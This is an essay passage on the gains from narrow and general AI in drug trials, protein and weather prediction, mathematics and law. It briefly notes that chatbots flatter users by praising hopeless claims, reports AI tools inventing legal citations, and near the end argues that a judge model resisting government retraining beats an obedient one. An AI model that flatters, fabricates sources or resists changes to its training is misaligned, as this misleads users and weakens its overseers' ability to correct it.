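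Discovering rentosertib with AI took 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says traditional methods would have taken three to four years, so the saving was up to two and a half years. But the lead investigator of the drug's phase 3 trial, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects three to four years from the start of that phase to approval, even if things go well. Insilico's developers acknowledge in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that faster discovery means nothing if the drugs then fail in trials.

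Amodei's answer is that better predictions would improve the trials too. He thinks many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of patients to see any effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group as

*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where δ is the average effect and σ measures how much patients vary. If lung capacity varies by 200 millilitres and a drug improves it by 50, each group needs 256 patients. If a better drug improves it by 100, each needs only 64. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked so well that regulators authorised them after about nine months.

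Stronger drugs would help, but some questions would still take a long time or many patients to answer. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. They also cannot prove in six months that a drug prevents dementia over ten years, though a reliable early sign in the blood might allow regulators to approve it sooner.

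Better predictions should also mean fewer failures. According to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, 45 per cent of drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI move on from phase 2, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. The FDA's figures for the other phases, as given by AIAIAI.FYI, are about 70 per cent for phase 1 and 25 to 30 per cent for phase 3. If those figures applied to both groups, eight or nine of every 100 drugs that enter trials would succeed at the AI companies' phase 2 rate, compared with five or six at the industry's.

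That would be a substantial improvement, and narrow systems would have produced much of it. But the 45 per cent comes from limited data, and young companies may have chosen easier diseases. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1 but might not keep that advantage later. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for motor neurone disease, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. Singh likewise says that AI speeds up early discovery but has not yet solved the problem of clinical success.

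The ten-year sum also leaves out the number of drugs in development at once. If AI let companies develop ten times as many drugs in parallel, each might still take 6.4 years, but ten times as many would eventually arrive every year. Amodei relies partly on such parallel work, which makes his forecast more plausible than the sum alone suggests. But ten times as many trials of the same size would need ten times as many patients. And when one discovery depends on the results of another, the waiting times add together, so two drugs developed one after the other would take 12.8 years.

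### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even powerful AI will take decades to change the world. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from diffusion, in which people and institutions adopt those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be especially slow where mistakes can kill, and think it should be.

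One of their examples is a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. It had looked accurate in the company's tests. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers checked it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw only one alert at a time and had no easy way to notice how often the system was wrong. A more intelligent system might make fewer mistakes, but hospitals would still need to check whether it did.

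The MASAI trial shows how long that can take. The first women enrolled in April 2021, and the result on interval cancers was published in January 2026. The software already existed, but the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear in women whose scans had looked clear, and greater intelligence would not have made those cancers appear sooner.

Amodei accepts all these delays, and his list of limits includes most of them. He and the sceptics differ over how quickly a superior intelligence could get round them, and we can't settle that from drugs like rentosertib, because the "geniuses" in his forecast did not help design them. People can also shorten the delays without a superintelligence, by paying for more trial centres, recruiting patients faster and reviewing results promptly. If those measures cut the six years of trials and approval to four, and narrow tools made discovery ten times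 faster, a drug would take 4.4 years. That is quicker than the six years it would take if a superintelligence discovered the drug instantly but trials and approval took as long as they do now.

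## What narrow and general AI deliver in science and mathematics

Medical researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, so extra intelligence can speed up only part of their work. Predicting the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather involves much less waiting, and mathematics involves almost none. If greater intelligence brings large benefits anywhere, it should bring them in these fields. Narrow systems have already achieved a great deal in predicting protein shapes and weather, but in mathematics general models have overtaken specialised ones within about two years.

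### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can determine the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but a difficult protein may take years. AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

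*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the second version of AlphaFold works. The system first searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one of them would spoil the fit. A neural network then moves back and forth between these sequences and a table of guesses about every pair of amino acids. The guesses have to agree with one another, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The network then turns the table into positions in space and repeats the process several times to refine them. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score from 0 to 100.

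AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists had deposited about 170,000 protein structures over half a century. Its developers then added its most confident predictions for other sequences to the training data. They tested it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

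DeepMind and its partners have since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can often look up in seconds a structure that might have taken years to measure. The predictions also help laboratories interpret their X-ray data. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold 2 does only what its developers built it to do, which is predict the shapes of proteins. It usually gives one fixed shape, although many proteins move between several, and some have stretches with no fixed shape. It was not designed to predict how a small mutation will affect a protein's stability. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules, but a good fit doesn't show that blocking the protein will cure a disease. The title of a 2023 paper by Terwilliger and colleagues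 describes the predictions as "valuable hypotheses". The team compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some of the parts predicted with the highest confidence were wrong.

### The weather

Conventional forecasting divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature and pressure in each will change. Learned models instead forecast from patterns in past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses the result to forecast six hours further. Forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip, while a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

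In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast on 39 years of weather data and compared it with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based system, which is widely regarded as the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, each a combination of a quantity such as temperature, a height and a time ahead.

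The European Centre put its learned model, AIFS, into official use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. It reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and said each forecast used about a thousandth as much energy as the physics-based model. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a learned model that predicts the paths of cyclones better than its physics-based model does, but their strength less well.

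These systems still depend on physics. The historical record they learn from combines observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps in measurements, and forecasters produce the starting point for each new forecast in a similar way. Learned models also struggle with unprecedented weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Centre's physics-based system beat several leading learned models on record heat, cold and wind. Learned models tend to underestimate a heatwave hotter than any in their data, whereas the laws of physics still apply to such a heatwave. This is a serious weakness because people most need a forecast when the weather is extreme.

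### Why these systems succeeded

Protein folding and weather forecasting are both well-posed problems, with a specific input (a protein's sequence or a given day's weather) and a definite answer. Both have plenty of past examples with known answers. They also have a clear measure of success, so developers can tell whether a change to the system has improved it.

People created most of these conditions. Biologists spent decades measuring protein structures and agreed to share them. They set up CASP because teams made claims that nobody could compare. Weather services had been recording observations and scoring their forecasts for even longer. A superintelligence without the Protein Data Bank would have had to work out protein structures from physics or do the experiments itself.

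Many valuable questions don't meet these conditions. A historian who asks why an empire fell has only one fall to study and no agreed way to score an answer. The case for general AI should be strongest for such questions, because a general model can bring knowledge from many fields to a question with few examples of its own. Research mathematics is a partial test of that case, because an unsolved problem has no past solutions to train on, but it is well posed and a proof is either right or wrong.

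### From provers to general models

The first AI systems to do well at advanced mathematics were specialised. DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Together with a companion system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind worked in ordinary English and reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit.

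A contributor to the Lean community forum (2025) explained that researchers had changed their approach. They had previously generated many formal problems and trained systems to search for proofs, much as earlier systems searched for moves in Go. Now they were teaching language models to write Lean, so a model could reason more like a mathematician and still have a computer check each step.

Results on research problems were poor at first. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten problems they had solved but not published. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' trials, leading models produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at the same problems. OpenAI thought six were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible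 gaps in at least one of those.

By May 2026, specialised and general systems were both producing new mathematics. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a specialised system that sometimes solved an open problem in about 24 hours, with a complete, machine-checked proof. That month, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved Paul Erdős's 1946 problem about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Axiom's founding mathematician called the two approaches "complementary, but different".

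General models then improved quickly. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model whose training began on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. Open problems are a harder test than the First Proof problems because they may not be solvable with known ideas. Somebody had already solved each First Proof problem, so known ideas had to be enough.

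### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

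Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the Navier–Stokes work involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. By contrast, nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average one needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

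The model received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on roughly one in eleven. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only what it judged significant, so this fraction is not quite a success rate. An independent advisory group of mathematicians helped with the release but did not endorse the findings.

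OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts. A company representative said that about half the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors that OpenAI found in the first day.

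Many of the proofs have a Lean version that a computer has checked. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he is fairly sure the proof is right but that almost nobody understands it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for as long as he had known her, found the manuscript so unclear that she compared it to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

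A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the conclusion is the one the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, but mistakenly types "at most 1,000". A proof could pass the check and establish only what mathematicians already knew. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a subtler mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The paper's argument still needs to be checked separately.

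The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so people can check that the proof is about the right thing.

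Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which algebraic expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by human mathematicians. On 24 November, OpenAI also claimed to have settled how fast anyone can multiply two large tables of numbers, a calculation at the heart of much scientific computing. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows and columns, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8. OpenAI says that the best possible method takes about *n* to the power 9/4, so doubling *n* multiplies it by only

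2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8.

The claim that no faster method exists surprised experts most. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any limit of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. The practical benefit is uncertain, because a method that is faster for enormous tables may be slower for the sizes people use.

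The evidence for these results varies widely. The Riemann proof has passed independent machine checks, while many of the October manuscripts have had no complete check of any kind. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills, another Millennium problem, because a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced. But even if a large share of the unchecked results are wrong, general models have done far more in mathematics than specialised provers had. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said that AI had risen within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

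### Whether the skill extends beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky sees the Riemann proof as a warning. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI, by contrast, raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views could be right, because a wedding plan is hard to test in advance.

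In laboratory sciences such as biology, it can also be hard to tell how much a model contributed to a discovery. Suppose biologists who have studied an enzyme for years share their findings with a model, which then suggests how the enzyme works. The company that built the model could truthfully announce that the model had helped with the discovery, whether it spotted the crucial pattern or only tidied up an explanation the biologists already had. To judge the model's contribution, we would need to compare its suggestion with what the biologists had told it. Even if it did spot the pattern, the case would be poor evidence that AI can make biological discoveries alone, because people chose the enzyme and studied it for years first.

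*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer answer, though only about two projects. The researchers took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would any NeurIPS submission.

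The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, often close to the researchers' own, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method existed. One of the researchers called this conclusion "a huge leap".

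The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found. In some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. But the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

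Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, but stronger models have appeared since, and mathematics shows how quickly such results can go out of date. The contrast with mathematics is still informative because Lean reports an error when a proof fails, and the model can try again. These agents had no comparable signal that a research question was worth another week of work.

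### What remains for people to do

Research includes choosing a question, designing a way to answer it and checking the result, and AlphaFold does none of these. A biologist decides which protein matters, uses AlphaFold to predict its shape, and tests the prediction in the laboratory. Likewise, people still have to decide whether to evacuate a town when they have a weather model's forecast.

General models now do more of the work, but less than the headlines suggest. People posed almost all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, some of them more than a century ago. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it, and that Claude then far outpaced him. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives its model more credit, saying the model generated the mathematical arguments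 while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

People may also have to recognise why a result matters. OpenAI's paper on multiplying tables of numbers contains an intermediate step about how large a circuit must be to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams recognised this step as a possible answer to a question open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this connection. The step still needs independent confirmation, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at the company had seen its importance.

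Whether leaving these tasks to people is a defect depends on what the research is for. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain on Friday loses nothing if the forecast involves no human insight. But if a disease is killing people and there are too few biologists to study it, more people die because a narrow tool needs a biologist to ask the right question. That is a defect, and a general model that could choose good experiments would be a great benefit.

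Mathematicians often want more from a proof than the answer. Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI, says that they prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. If nobody understands a proof, mathematicians get the answer but miss most of what they hoped to learn. The Association for Human Mathematics went further after the October release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

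Checking can also become the slowest part of the work. If an expert needed two weeks to read each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take one person nearly 28 years. A machine that produced ten times as many papers would not give people ten times as much understanding unless it also became much better at explaining them. OpenAI has promised clearer papers, which would help more than another few hundred theorems.

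### Problems that need agreement

Altman lists fixing the climate among future triumphs. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticises the assumption that enough intelligence amounts to "virtual omnipotence". People already know that burning less coal, oil and gas would slow climate change, which makes it a good example of the problem with this assumption.

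The ecologist Garrett Hardin described problems of this type in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herdsman on a shared pasture gains the full value of an extra cow, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin said that such problems have no technical solution, by which he meant one that changes only techniques and requires little change in people's values.

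Suppose there are 100 similar countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 100 − 10 = 90. But a country that refuses while the other 99 cut gains 99, and one that cuts alone loses 9. Each government does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Refusing isn't a mistake in their reasoning, so a superintelligence that advised one of them and cared only about that country would also recommend it.

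The best answer to Hardin is that new techniques can change the costs. If a machine invented clean energy so cheap that cutting emissions cost a country only 0.5, each country would do it for its own sake, without a treaty. Falling prices for solar panels and batteries have already moved the world some way in this direction without a superintelligence. A superintelligence might do much more, and it could also make treaties easier to enforce by detecting cheating. But governments would still have to build the power stations and decide who paid for them. If the machine forced them to, it would be ruling them, and most people who want its help don't want that.

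Some inventions would create new disagreements. Suppose a machine found a safe, cheap way to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. One country could act alone, and the others would have to live with the temperature it chose. India might want the world two degrees cooler, while Russia might prefer to keep the new wheat fields that warming had made possible in the north. They would still disagree even if the machine calculated exactly what each country stood to gain or lose.

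## What narrow and general AI deliver in law

Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so it is natural to hope that a superior AI would make justice cheaper and fairer. AI already finds cases and drafts documents for lawyers, and it advises people who have no lawyer. It could also decide cases. We can mostly evaluate AI in the first two roles by its results, as we do in medicine, but an AI that decides cases may need more than good results.

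### Research and drafting

A lawyer arguing that a landlord must repair a roof looks for earlier rulings on similar facts, because courts generally follow them. A chatbot can write the argument in seconds, but it sometimes makes up the rulings, an error called hallucination. The chatbot has learned to produce plausible text, and an invented case name can look as plausible as a real one.

Companies that sell legal research software tried to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches real cases and statutes, then passes what it finds to a language model, which bases its answer on those documents. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested that kind of claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Using a method they had fixed in advance, they put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and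 Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4.

Even the lower rate is high for daily use. If each answer has a 17 per cent chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, a lawyer who asks five questions has a

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

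chance of getting at least one bad answer. The rate in ordinary work may be lower, since some of the test questions contained deliberate mistakes. But retrieval can't remove every error. The software may find a real case about a different question, or one that a higher court has since overturned.

These products have changed a lot since 2024, and their error rates may have fallen, but the problem has not gone away. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes an American appeal from April 2026 in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool.

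Experiments on legal tasks give a better idea of the benefits. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but that their work improved only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) tested newer tools. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, and two with Vincent, a retrieval tool made for lawyers.

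This time both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work as well as its speed. On five of the six tasks, their productivity (quality for the time spent) rose by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview and by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent. The students analysed problems in more depth with o1-preview, but their work also contained some hallucinations. With Vincent, they made about as many such errors as students without AI.

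The participants were students doing set exercises rather than lawyers with real clients, and the models are now old. Still, a general model became more reliable when engineers connected it to a specialised legal library, and in every case a person read the draft before anyone relied on it.

### Invented citations

Some lawyers skip that reading. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one in Louisiana whose law clerk found made-up quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without checking it. The judge found seven false or misleading quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

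The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025. On 12 October 2026 the list contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by the barrister Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

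Charlotin counts court decisions that discuss hallucinated material, most often fake citations, so his total is not the number of false filings or punishments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, explains why the number of false filings must be higher. Many fakes go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most decisions of American state trial courts never reach the databases researchers search.

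*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully or using better tools, but the fall may also shrink as people find more decisions from those months.

A simple program can detect an invented case by looking up its name in a database of real ones, and Charlotin has built a checker. Catching a real case that the lawyer has misdescribed is harder, because someone has to read the case and understand the argument. A better general model might help with that, but it could also make errors that are harder to spot.

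### People without a lawyer

A tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer has more to gain from AI than a law firm does. She needs to know which form to fill in, what to say on it and when to file it, and a chatbot can explain all this for free at any hour.

More Americans are going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94 per cent afterwards. The share had hardly changed for years and then climbed steadily, as we would expect if people were gradually learning to use a new tool. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise. It was concentrated in cases such as consumer credit disputes, where the main task is to write a clear account of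 what happened, and was almost absent in patent and securities cases.

Neither study can show that AI caused the rise, because everybody got access to chatbots at the same time. For further evidence, Cohen-Sasson examined the style of more than 12,000 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and flagged those with the uniform sentences and stock phrases typical of AI. Flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. The people who filed them won no more often than other filers, though so few in either group won that the comparison means little.

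Chatbots make it easier to file weak cases as well as strong ones, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI ruined good cases. Because chatbots tend to agree with users, they may tell someone that a hopeless claim is excellent. An AI-written complaint can also quote plenty of law and still leave out the facts a judge needs.

More people could win even if each person's chance of winning stayed the same. People representing themselves filed 4,152 cases in an average quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards. If two in every hundred won in both periods, the number of winners would rise from about 83 to about 128 a quarter. But the extra cases take up judges' time, and the number of judges has barely grown. Shah and Levy found that by 2025 the volume of motions, orders and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases was 158 per cent above its earlier average. In Britain, the president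 of the Law Society complains of sixty rambling pages where a person would once have written three, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*.

Estimates of how many complaints AI writes are less reliable. Shah and Levy's detector found AI text in 18 per cent of a sample from early 2026. Another team found signs of it in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, which describes that work, adds that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that detectors are especially likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language, as many people without lawyers do. Cohen-Sasson's comparison of outcomes has a similar weakness, because it relies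 on writing style as a sign of AI.

We would learn much more from a randomised trial. Stanford University (2026) announced in August that its researchers were running one with people who represent themselves, and would also test AI tools for tenants. Even sensible help can do harm. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), an Arizona study found that giving tenants facing eviction a link to an ordinary website harmed them. On the website, they could check their case, download arguments and have their court forms filled in automatically.

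David Freeman Engstrom, one of the Stanford researchers, blames much of the difficulty on "procedures built by lawyers for lawyers". If he is right, a court could help many tenants by replacing a twelve-page form with a one-page one. This would require no AI, but judges and legislators would have to agree to it.

### An AI judge and human judges on the same appeal

Deciding a case differs from helping someone argue it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges and law students. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The legal question was the same in all four, so the defendant's likeability should have made no difference.

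Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students responded in much the same way. The professional judges instead favoured the sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a "formalist judge", one who applies the rules as they stand.

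This can easily look like superior judging. Two people who have done the same thing should get the same ruling, even if one is more sympathetic. Sympathy also tends to favour people who resemble the judge. Judges who had good reasons to consider a defendant's character could have stated them, but in the original experiment they wrote about precedent and policy and did not mention character.

The result can also look like a failure of judgement. Suppose a woman misses a 28-day deadline to appeal by one day because she was unconscious in hospital. A formalist would turn her away, but a wiser judge might see that nobody who wrote the rule had such a case in mind, and let her appeal. Legislators could add an exception for hospital patients, but the next person might be late because of a flood. No list of exceptions covers every case, so someone has to recognise when a rule has stopped serving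 its purpose.

Both readings have some truth. A judge could openly give the woman's illness as a reason for leniency and apply it to everyone in her position. The same isn't true of the war crimes defendant's likeability, so the experiment is better evidence of the judges' bias than of their wisdom. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have recognised the woman's case as an exception. Posner and Saran conclude that courts should use AI to support human judgement rather than to replicate it.

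The experiment also doesn't show that language models follow rules consistently in general. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) asked models how legal wording applied to particular facts, and found that changing the format of a question could completely change the answer. If a model says that a drone is an aircraft when asked for "yes" or "no", but says that it isn't when asked to choose from a list, a lawyer could win by choosing the format. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, likewise argue that such models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

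Future models will probably be more stable, but some legal questions have no answer that a neutral machine could find. If a constitution forbids "cruel" punishments, a judge must decide whether the word covers what people thought cruel when they wrote it or what people think cruel now. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the hope of removing human subjectivity from judging back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and warn that a model's apparent neutrality may hide choices like this one. A superintelligence could set out the arguments for each reading better than any lawyer, but if it also decided between them, it would be making that choice for everyone.

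### The right to rule

A ruling takes effect only if someone with the authority to make it does so, whereas a drug that cures malaria works whether a chemist, a machine or a lucky accident produced it. Suppose a retired judge watches a trial from the public gallery and works out the correct verdict, while the judge on the bench gets it wrong. The retired judge still can't send anyone to prison or set anyone free, because she has no authority over the case.

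A machine that made fewer mistakes than any human judge might still lack the right to rule. A court can take away someone's money, children or freedom without their agreement. Many people will obey a ruling they think mistaken because of things that accuracy doesn't provide: the law gave the judge her power, she had to give reasons in public, and others can overrule her or remove her from office.

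We could give a machine some of them. Electronic systems now call the lines at major tennis tournaments, and players accept the calls because the organisers adopted the systems under the rules. Similarly, a legislature could appoint a machine to decide parking disputes. The machine could also publish its reasons. Those reasons might not reflect what produced its decision, but the judges in the war crimes experiment had that problem too. In either case, a higher court can examine the stated reasons.

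Someone who answers for the decision is harder to replace. In October 2026, an American appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case about what schools may teach. His court had issued an order that cited a non-existent ruling, misquoted the law and relied on statements by fictitious people. He said a law clerk had used AI and the errors were clerical. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the appeals court replied that "an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings." The clerk and the software produced the text, but the judge had to answer for it. If AI replaced the judge, the losing side could blame the company that trained the model, the officials who bought it or the legislators who approved it, and each could blame the others.

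One model deciding every case would also concentrate power. A government that wants different rulings from a thousand judges has to persuade or replace many of them. If one model made all the rulings, the government might only need to change the model's training, so an obedient model would be worse here than one that resisted such changes.

Even so, people already accept automatic decisions that are quick and open to appeal. Most drivers caught by a speed camera, for example, pay the computer-issued fine without speaking to an official. The legal writer David Lat, who was waiting months to contest a traffic ticket, says in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggests trying AI in minor cases if everyone involved agrees.

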